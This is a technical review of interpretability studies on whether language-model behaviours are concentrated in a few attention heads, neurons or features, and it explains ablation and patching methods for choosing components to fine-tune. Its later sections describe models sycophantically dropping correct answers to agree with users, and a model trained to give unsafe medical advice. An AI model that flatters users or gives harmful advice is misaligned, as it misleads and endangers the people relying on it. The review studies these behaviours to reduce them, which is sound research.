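In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report an extreme case from in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals ("cat" → "CAT"), followed by a new input. They then replaced the residual stream at one token with its average from prompts for another task and checked whether the model switched to that task.

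Replacing either the last token of the examples or the first token of the new input never did this at any of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the last example token with 100% accuracy at the layers listed, so information can be present at a position without the model depending on that position.

Replacing the stream at all the example tokens together in layer 8 did switch the task. In the best-documented pair, the model moved from repeating a word to capitalising it, or the reverse, in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the examples' output tokens gave 94%, and replacing only their input tokens gave 0%. The effect appeared only with many positions:

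| Output positions replaced | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% |
| 10 | 10% |
| All | 90% |

The 96% is far above the average of 16.7% across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer seemed to require matching output formats. It was 0% between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added. The patch may therefore carry something closer to an output template than to a general representation of the task, as Cheng and Zhang argue.

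The single-position failure is less surprising than it sounds, because changing one token leaves the other four examples intact, and they still point to the original task. Transfer is also an all-or-nothing metric like accuracy, so a patch could shift the logits substantially and still score 0%. Finally, the experiment shows that the information is spread across token positions, but not whether few or many heads wrote it, since the same weights process every position and the patched residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers. The number of heads matters more to a developer choosing which weights to train.

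### Ablating the top components in order

A cumulative ablation curve shows how much of the behaviour disappears as a researcher removes more of the top components:

1. Rank the components by patch score on half of the prompts, using signed scores so that components that work against the behaviour come last.
2. On the other half, ablate the top component, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on.
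3. At each step, record the share of the gap lost.
4. At each step, repeat the measurement with many random sets of the same number and type of components, preferably from the same layers.

Components-to-80% is the smallest number of removed components from which the curve stays at or above 80%. The curve can reach 80% earlier and then dip, because removing a component that works against the behaviour may bring some of it back. If accuracy is the metric, the intact model's accuracy should count as no loss and chance accuracy as a 100% loss. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so a fall in accuracy from 100% to 60% is an 80% loss.

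The random sets are essential because ablating enough of any model will break it. If removing the top five heads eliminates 80% of the behaviour and removing five random heads eliminates 3%, the top-ranked heads matter more to the behaviour than most heads do. If it takes the top 60 heads to reach 80%, and removing 60 random heads does the same damage, the curve gives no evidence of localisation. The random sets are matched to the top set by layer so that the top set doesn't do more damage just because it contains early components that every task needs.

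A small components-to-80% value shows that removing a few components can break the behaviour, but the mechanism may include more. In the AND and chain cases above, removing one head is enough to break the behaviour, although five take part. A second curve, which restores the top components in the corrupted run, gives 5 for the AND gate and so distinguishes it from the chain. Neither curve measures the length of a chain, which requires tracing the connections between its heads.

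The ranking can also miss components that become important only after others are removed. A greedy search can find some of these by rescoring the remaining components after each removal and removing the new top one. For ten removals among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 1,395 runs per pair of prompts, compared with about 154 for one ranking and its curve. A greedy search can still miss an OR pair, because both heads score zero until one is removed. Testing every pair of heads would find it in 10,296 runs, but testing every set of five would take about 481 million.

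Yan and colleagues make a joint search practical by partly replacing many components at once. Each component gets an adjustable weight that mixes its normal and counterfactual activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, while a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many components the search selects. On a gender-bias test in GPT-2 medium, this method was 229 times as fast as the greedy search and nearly as effective, and it found more influential sets than ranking components by their individual scores.

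### Keeping only the top set

The reverse test ablates every component outside the top set. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives the usual criterion that performance must stay within a chosen margin of the full model's. The researcher can start by keeping only the top component and add more until 80% of the behaviour returns. As a control, the researcher keeps random sets of the same size, which should recover almost none of the behaviour.

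The result depends heavily on which components are left intact by default, such as the MLP blocks in the test of the 26-head IOI circuit. The ablation method also matters more in this test than in the cumulative curve, because nearly all of the model's activations are replaced. If several heads form an OR gate, so that any one of them can produce the effect alone, a set that includes only one of them can still pass.

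For fine-tuning, failing this test matters less than failing the ablation test. A developer who trains only the top components leaves the rest of the model running, so the top components do not have to perform the task alone. But if they cannot, other components also contribute, and some of those may preserve the old behaviour after training.

### Other tasks and other prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a task's important components stay the same across prompts (consistency) and differ from those for other tasks (specificity). It used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, one easier and one harder.

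For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated scores from gradients and selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did all of this once with heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons, and calculated three measures:

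- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's own top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity** is the accuracy after ablating a matched random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If these are 80%, 30% and 90%, necessity is 50/90, or 0.56.
- **The specificity gap** is how much accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus its average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

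The table gives results for two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP uses a modified backward pass. Reuse is a median, and the other values are averages.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

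The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific but covered only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

The lack of specificity comes partly from scoring heads and MLP blocks in one list. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are 4% of the components, but the EAP-IG circuit for addition included all 28 of them. Zeroing every MLP block would damage performance on almost any task. Including them all also makes a properly matched control impossible, because no MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. Ranking and testing the heads separately would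 avoid both problems.

The scoring method also had a large effect on which components were included in a circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. A developer who relied on one method could be training components whose selection depends more on the method than on the task.

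Ablating only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Even ablating neuron circuits had considerable side effects. Addition, the colour question and both sets of science questions lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when Li and Subramani ablated another task's neurons in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 55% to 100% when they ablated the task's own neurons.

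On IOI, a set of components that is important across many prompts can still miss the mechanism. Li and Subramani also tested learned features in Gemma-2-2B, which behaved much like neurons overall. Ablating the 256 features that were important on at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each individual prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

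Low overlap between circuits from two random halves of the same prompts suggests noise. If the halves of each kind of prompt agree but circuits from different kinds overlap little, that suggests different mechanisms. Both comparisons need a chance baseline. Two random sets of 20 heads from a total of 144 share 2.8 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.08 by the measure above.

Sun compared addition problems in Gemma-2-2B across 64 combinations of operand lengths, from one digit plus one digit to eight plus eight. He scored more than 79,000 connections for each combination and correlated the rankings. All 64 combinations formed one group at a correlation threshold of 0.4 but split into about five at 0.6, with separate groups for a longer first number and a longer second number. Accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between some combinations that had the same two lengths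 in opposite order.

The differences between the groups suggest that the model does not use one fixed procedure for all additions. But noise among thousands of unimportant connections can lower a rank correlation even when the main connections are the same. A more direct test would be to compare the groups' top connections and to ablate one group's top connections on another group's problems.

### How the results change the verdict

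The concentration of the scores gives a provisional verdict, which the joint tests can confirm or overturn:

| Scores | Joint tests | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Ablating the top set does little | Not shown to be sparse; look for backups and OR gates |
| Concentrated | Random sets do as much damage | No evidence of localisation |
| Concentrated | The top set damages unrelated tasks equally | Sparse but general-purpose; a risky place to train |
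| Concentrated | The top set is necessary and specific but fails alone | A few critical components in a wider mechanism |
| Concentrated | Each kind of prompt has a different top set | Sparse for each kind, more spread out for the whole behaviour |
| Concentrated | The top set passes every test, and random sets fail | Sparse, for these components and prompts |
| Diffuse or near zero | A small set breaks the behaviour, and random sets don't | Sparse but redundant |
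| Diffuse | The curve rises slowly, and joint searches find no small set | Diffuse, for these components |

Many results will fall between these rows, for example when the top set does twice as much damage to its own task as to others. Before running the tests, the researcher should therefore decide how many components a small set can contain and how much damage to other tasks is acceptable. For fine-tuning, both limits depend on how many weights the developer is willing to train and which other abilities the model must keep.

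## What has been measured in attention heads and layers

Most studies of attention heads rank the heads, switch off the highest-ranked ones and report how far performance falls. This can show that a few heads are necessary for a behaviour, but not how evenly the other heads share the rest of the effect. One exception, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), measures concentration by computing the normalised entropy of attribution scores, but across layers rather than heads.

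### Ablating random subsets of heads

Bair and colleagues looked for the heads behind four capabilities (mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming) in three Llama and three Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a greedy search for the five most important ones takes 5,120 evaluations. To save time, they used compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the steps were:

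1. Choose 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of about 20 heads each, balanced so that every head appears about equally often.
3. For each subset, set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on the 100 questions.
4. Estimate each head's effect with a Lasso, a linear regression that penalises large effects and sets many small ones to exactly zero.
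5. Ablate the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects together, and measure accuracy on the full dataset and on other tasks.

The Lasso chooses the effects x that minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs, yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i ablated head j and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

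The table shows accuracy before and after ablating the five heads found for each task. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K | Share lost | MBPP | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 69% | 32.2% → 25.3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 62% | 46.2% → 35.8% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 52% | 58.4% → 46.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | 50% | 53.6% → 4.6% | 91% |
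| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | 73% | 37.6% → 2.7% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | 51% | 36.0% → 0.0% | 100% |

The often-quoted "up to 60%" refers to Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell by 60.5 percentage points, a relative drop of 73%. Ablating the maths heads lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points, and ablating the code heads lowered it by at most 3.7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 36 points, compared with 41 points when they were replaced with zeros.

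Two of the heads found in Llama-3.1-8B, head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16, account for most of the damage to mathematics. An earlier study that Bair and colleagues cite found that one attends to the second number in a sum and the other to the first. This would explain why the model needs these heads but can't do arithmetic with them alone, because they only pick out the numbers and other components have to do the calculation.

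Ablating five heads does not remove 80% of most of these capabilities. In one set of results for Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 62% of the accuracy on mathematics, 27% on code and 53% on rhyming, so components-to-80% is above five for each of these lists. Ablating the first swearing head cut the number of swear words by 82%. Adding the second reduced the loss to 75%, and the loss stayed above 80% only from the third head on, so components-to-80% is three. The swearing result is based on only twelve prompts.

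Long answers can make a modest impairment look severe. If a problem takes ten correct steps and an ablation lowers the accuracy of each step from 98% to 90%, the accuracy on whole problems falls from 82% to 35%. Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because ablating the maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B also cut its accuracy on short arithmetic problems from 85% to 25%. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, ablating the heads found on GSM8K barely changed arithmetic accuracy, which fell from 51.7% to 49.7%.

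The Qwen baselines are also odd, because the 14-billion-parameter model solved far fewer GSM8K problems than the 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the scores partly reflect whether a model writes its answers in the expected form. A head that affects the form of the answer could then be mistaken for a maths head.

### Heads that damage many tasks

The search also returned "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers. Removing head 29 of layer 1 from Llama-3.1-8B cut average accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model then often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, or wrote the same function whatever the programming problem. Bair and colleagues removed such heads from their lists before testing for side effects. A developer should do the same, but this filter partly explains why the side effects were small. Ranking heads by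 damage alone would have produced a less specific list.

Hazardous knowledge was much harder to localise. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, ablating the top five heads for each subject in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. No other search method did much better.

In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, removing head 14 of layer 0 reduced accuracy to about chance on all three subjects and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in a similar format. It had little effect on most other tasks. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head helps the model answer knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. A developer who instead concluded that the head stores hazardous knowledge would train the wrong component, and the model might still give the information in ordinary prose.

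### Whether a method that assumes sparsity can show it

The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. It would return a top five even for a task that depends equally on every head. The Lasso also sets weak effects to zero, so a Gini coefficient computed from its estimates would be high partly because of the penalty.

The evidence for sparsity comes from the last step, which ablates the chosen heads and does not depend on either assumption. This step can fail, as it did for WMDP. When it succeeds, it shows that ablating a few heads is enough to break the capability.

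When a search fails to find a small set of critical heads, either no such set exists or the search missed it. For rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five heads found by greedy search removed 91% of the ability, compared with 53% for compressed sensing. For code, even ablating the heads found by greedy search removed only 34%, which is better evidence that no small set of heads is critical there.

Redundant heads are particularly easy to miss. If each run ablates 2% of the heads, a given pair has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being ablated together in any one run, and only a 4% chance of this happening at least once in 100 runs. Two heads that can replace each other would therefore almost always look unimportant.

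Each head also appears in only about two of the 100 runs, and accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. This is enough to find a head with a 28-point effect on accuracy, but not to rank the weaker ones. With 100 runs, the method found on average a third of the top five heads from one-at-a-time testing, and with 300 runs it found about half. One-at-a-time testing is an imperfect standard when heads interact. In GPT-2 small, the heads that Yan and colleagues selected jointly had an overlap of 0.64 with those chosen by a greedy search, but only 0.44 with those chosen by their individual scores.

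### Grouped-query attention and the contrast between Qwen and Pythia

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model's type of attention affects concentration more than its size does. The paper compares Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. It counts the ablations needed to remove 80% of the performance on IOI, induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) and factual recall. Factual recall has two versions, one with the facts each model knows and one with the facts all models in its family know.

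| Model | IOI | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | >20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The counts for Qwen and Pythia are not comparable, because each ablation in Qwen removes a key-value head that six or seven query heads share. On IOI, one ablation in Qwen disables more query heads than the two to five that need to be disabled in Pythia. On induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Factual recall is the only task where the gap between most of the models is too large for the different units to account for. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that researchers can avoid the mismatch in units by zeroing the output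 of one query head at a time, which leaves the rest of its group intact.

Shared keys and values may still matter for fine-tuning, since Bair and colleagues sometimes found several of a task's top heads in the same group.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0, where ablating a head may damage performance on many tasks. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from the middle of the model instead of one from the same layer, so it cannot rule out such general damage.

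Other results make general damage more likely. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head ranks first for both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top five IOI heads are heads 1 to 5 of layer 0, and Bair and colleagues classed head 3 of this layer as universal. Removing head 3 alone cut accuracy by 41 points on mathematics and 44 on code, but by only 5 on general benchmarks.

**Weak behaviour and noisy rankings**

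Before any ablation, average logit differences on IOI ranged from 0.29 in Pythia-160M to 1.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At these values the right name is 1.3 to 3.9 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times in GPT-2 small, so a small disturbance can remove 80% of the behaviour.

Venkatesh ranked the IOI heads using only 20 sentences. For the top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the logit difference dropped by 0.77 in this ranking and by 0.54 in a later check. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drops were 1.86 and 2.40. Errors of this size matter little if one head dominates, but Pythia's top heads had scores of only 0.11 to 0.25. A noisy ranking would put some irrelevant heads near the top, so more of Pythia's heads would have to be ablated than with an accurate ranking.

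The Pythia and Qwen families differ in their training data, tokenizer and training methods as well as in their attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require a matched pair of models, one with it and one without. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia completing a sentence and Qwen answering a question.

The choice of facts had a very large effect in Pythia-6.9B. Breaking recall took 4 ablations for the model's own facts and 93 for the shared ones. Breaking Pythia-160M took ablating 135 of its 144 heads, so the result shows little more than that the model fails when almost all its heads are ablated. Its induction result is also uninformative because the model could not do the task before any ablation.

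Venkatesh also reports a sudden shift from later layers to layer 0 between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about the smallest model. Its table and one passage give one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but another passage gives eight, which fits better with the paper's description of a partial backup pathway in that model.

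Grouped-query attention does not guarantee concentration. All the models Bair and colleagues tested use it, yet removing five heads cut coding performance by at least 91% in Qwen and by only about a fifth in Llama.

### Heads that help, hinder or do nothing

*Causal Head Gating* measures something closer to how many heads a task can use. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). It adjusts all the gates together so that the model predicts the right text, without changing the model's weights.

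A gate near 1 could mean that a head is useful or merely that it does no harm. To distinguish these cases, the method fits the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a weak push towards 1 and once with a weak push towards 0. A helpful head stays on in both fits, a harmful one stays off in both, and an irrelevant one follows the push. If G⁺ is the gate after the push towards 1 and G⁻ the gate after the push towards 0, the scores are:

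- facilitation = G⁻
- interference = 1 − G⁺
- irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

For example, a head with gates of 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.90 for facilitation and about 0.10 for irrelevance. A head with gates of 0.98 and 0.03 scores 0.03 for facilitation and 0.95 for irrelevance.

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of attention heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitating syntax or commonsense tasks, and 53% scored that high for mathematics. A quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B would be more than 250.

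The lists changed considerably when the researchers repeated the fit with different random seeds. The table shows the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that facilitated each task in all ten fits, and the percentage that did so in at least one.

| Task | All fits | At least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

The paper attributes the variation to the model having many sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could also come from heads whose effects are so small that chance determines their gates. In either case, training the heads selected by a single fit would be risky.

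Bair and colleagues also tested mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, and their results can be reconciled with these. About half the heads may help with mathematics, while a few matter so much that removing five heads cuts accuracy by half. The two studies also used different versions of the model, different problems and different metrics. The proportion of helpful heads depends on the 0.5 cut-off and the strength of the push, so, like a count of ablations, it does not measure concentration.

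A variant of the method looks for specificity by fitting gates that suppress the model's ability to infer tasks from examples but preserve its ability to follow written instructions. On a task left out of the fitting, accuracy with examples fell to zero, and accuracy with instructions remained robust for three of the six tasks tested this way. The heads for the two abilities therefore seem separable for some tasks but not for others.

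### Reasoning in many steps

Longer reasoning also appears to depend on many heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning. With all 1,920 heads intact, the model solved 64% of a set of mathematics problems. Ablating 128 receiver heads did not significantly change accuracy, ablating 256 reduced it slightly, and ablating 512 reduced it to 28%.

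Much of that damage comes from removing so many heads, regardless of which ones. When the researchers left out unfinished answers, accuracy was 29% after ablating 512 receiver heads and 39% after ablating 512 other heads chosen at random. The small effect of ablating the first 128 also does not rule out a critical set of five, because the researchers chose the heads by where they attended and could have missed heads with a large effect on the answer.

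*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected heads separately for each of 32 questions. The selections covered 89 to 99 different heads in total, compared with 175 to 186 for a control with random activations. Some heads therefore recur across questions, but a developer would still have to train about 90 heads to cover all the questions.

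Results can depend heavily on the ablation method. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation of either the heads linked to reasoning or those already important in the base model reduced performance from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation did not distinguish the two groups, the researchers relied on zero ablation. For the maths heads studied by Bair and colleagues, mean and zero ablation gave consistent results, which makes that finding more convincing.

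### Dispositions and changes from training

A disposition is a general tendency, such as agreeing with the user. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, selected science questions on which a model switched from the correct answer when the user stated a wrong one. They then patched each head's activations from the run without the user's answer into the run with it.

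They also swapped the letters of two answer choices to separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that retrieve an answer. The swap changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads in layer 17 and later mattered in both experiments, while a few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a small set of these early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

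Mostly the same heads also carried opinions in other formats. Eight of the top ten were the same for trivia questions without answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads made the original answer less likely. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B than in Llama. All three models use grouped-query attention, so it can't explain this difference.

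An informal forum post from 2026 describes a more diffuse kind of sycophancy, measured with two-choice questions about a chat model's character. Removing nine heads and three slices of MLP blocks reduced sycophantic answers from 97% to 78% and lowered accuracy on a science test by 3 points. This result need not conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who traced how one stated opinion affects the answer, because the post's questions test a broader tendency that may depend on many signals.

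The same post reports that 17 heads can repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice. The author ran the original and retrained models on the same question and copied activations from the original into the retrained one. The 1,008 candidates were 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. The author tested the 200 that training had changed most, then built a set one unit at a time, keeping each unit that made the advice safer without lowering the science score.

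When the 17 heads were patched, 27 of the model's 36 answers were judged safe by another language model, compared with 3 for the retrained model and 30 for the original. With only 36 questions, the 95% interval for the patched model is wide, at about 59% to 86%. Patching the heads improved the score on multiple-choice medical questions by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for patching 17 random units. But it also raised the score on the science control by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the effect was not purely medical.

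In Llama-3.1-8B, a set of 14 units raised the faulty model's safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. An earlier search with a stricter limit had stopped at five units, which had little effect. Both experiments used one random seed and one way of training the faulty model. They also do not establish whether the fault lies in the 17 heads, because the copied activations already include the effects of all the original model's earlier layers. The units that training had changed most were not the ones that repaired the model best.

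In a similar comparison, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a single head can account for much of a change caused by training. An empty reasoning block in the prompt normally makes Qwen3 answer without reasoning first. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, shifted the model's activations back towards its reasoning mode. Copying one head from the trained model into the original produced 44% of this shift in the 8-billion-parameter model, 37% in the 4-billion and 54% in the 1.7-billion.

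The figures were almost the same on 60 responses that were not used to rank the heads, so lucky selection does not explain them. The percentages measure a shift in activations, not how often the model reasons. Like other patch scores, they are not shares of a whole.

### Task type, components and scale

The table compares the main results by type of behaviour. None of them uses a concentration measure.

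| Behaviour | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1 key-value head in Qwen2.5, 2 to 5 heads in Pythia | Ablations to 80% loss |
| Factual recall | 1 key-value head in Qwen2.5, 4 to 135 heads in Pythia | Ablations to 80% loss |
| Maths word problems | 5 heads remove 50% to 73% of accuracy | Loss from a fixed number of ablations |
| Mathematics | 53% of heads help | Heads above a cut-off |
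| Agreeing with a stated opinion | A small set in Llama, more heads in Mistral and Gemma | Joint ablation |
| Bad medical advice | 17 heads give 27 of 36 safe answers | Joint patching |
| Switching to reasoning mode | 1 head produces 37% to 54% of the shift | Single patch score |

Narrow tasks do not always involve fewer heads than broad ones. Factual recall in Pythia took far more ablations than IOI, although both need only a one-word answer. A better predictor may be whether the behaviour depends on moving one particular piece of information, such as a number in a sum, the user's stated opinion or the marker that switches off reasoning. Attention heads move information between positions, so a few heads can be critical even when many other components process the information afterwards. This explanation fits the cases above, but nobody has tested it across a wide range of tasks.

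Studies that score only heads can also mislead about the whole model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched every head and MLP block in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B to see which affected the choice between two tools. Fewer than 5% of heads had a disproportionate share of the attention effect. Heads together accounted for 80% to 88% of the summed effect, but this is because there are many more heads than MLP blocks. The average MLP block had 1.9 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.2 times in Qwen.

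The evidence that larger models localise capabilities more strongly is mixed. Bair and colleagues conclude that they do, but their results for mathematics do not support this once each model's loss in accuracy is divided by its original accuracy. In Llama, the share of accuracy lost falls from 69% to 52% as the model grows, and in Qwen it is highest in the middle-sized model. On code, the share rises slightly with size in Qwen and shows no clear trend in Llama.

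Comparisons between model sizes depend on whether heads are counted or expressed as a share of the model's total. Five heads are 1% of the total in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The number of heads that must be ablated to break induction rises from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. Induction would therefore seem less concentrated in the larger model by count, but more concentrated by share.

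*Causal Head Gating* instead found nearly the same distribution of scores in all four Llama models. If the proportion of helpful heads is constant, the 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 heads, has twice as many helpful heads as the 1-billion-parameter model, with 512. The similarity may be specific to these closely related models. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masked heads one at a time and found that the distribution of their importance varied strikingly between models.

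## What changes with neurons, features and learned subspaces

A head or an MLP block is a fixed part of the model, so researchers who score heads agree on what a head is. The activity inside these parts is a list of numbers that researchers can describe using different axes. The choice of axes can make a concentrated effect look evenly spread without changing the model.

### The same effect on two sets of axes

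Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and the metric equals x. The activation is (1, 0) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the corrupted run. Restoring x alone closes the whole gap in the metric between the two runs, and restoring y alone has no effect, so x scores 1 and y scores 0.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Both equal 0.71 in the clean run, and the metric becomes (u + v)/√2. Restoring either coordinate alone raises the metric to 0.71/√2 = 0.5.

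| Axes | Scores | Gini coefficient | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0 | 0.5, the maximum for two | 1 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each token position. An effect along a single direction can therefore have a participation ratio anywhere from 1 to 4,096, depending on which axes are used to measure it.

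The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. A developer could rotate them, adjust all the weights that read from or write to the stream, and get the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation. The neurons of an MLP block are different. The model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating their axes would change what the model computes. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes were rotated so that the same vector became (0, 1.41), the function would leave it unchanged. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they have some reason to expect meaningful quantities to line up with it.

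### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Training favours storing more features than a model has axes, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero removes this error. When two are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5, so information is lost.

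Huang and Hahn argue from this that features should share dimensions mainly when they rarely occur together. They trained a toy network to store 40 features in 12 numbers. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group active at a time. The network learned overlapping directions for features in the same group and perpendicular directions for features in different groups.

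Under superposition, a feature is generally spread across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. Scores for single neurons can therefore look diffuse even if the model uses only a few features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features. It rewrites an activation as

activation = Σ (strength of feature i × direction i) + constant + error

The autoencoder learns many more directions than there are axes, and training pushes it to keep the reconstruction error small while using few features at a time. Some error always remains, so the features don't capture all of the model's computation.

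### Subject-verb agreement in features and in neurons

After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used four kinds of sentence like this to compare features with neurons in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They estimated a score for each unit at each token position, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest with their averages. They then measured how much of the behaviour remained on new sentences:

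faithfulness = (circuit − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

If the metric is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3/4.

About 100 features in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. Replacing the activations of a few features with their averages was enough to eliminate the behaviour, but eliminating it with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

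The comparison favours features in one respect, because it counts the autoencoder's error as a single unit in a feature circuit, although the error is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early units respond to particular words, which differ between the training and test sentences.

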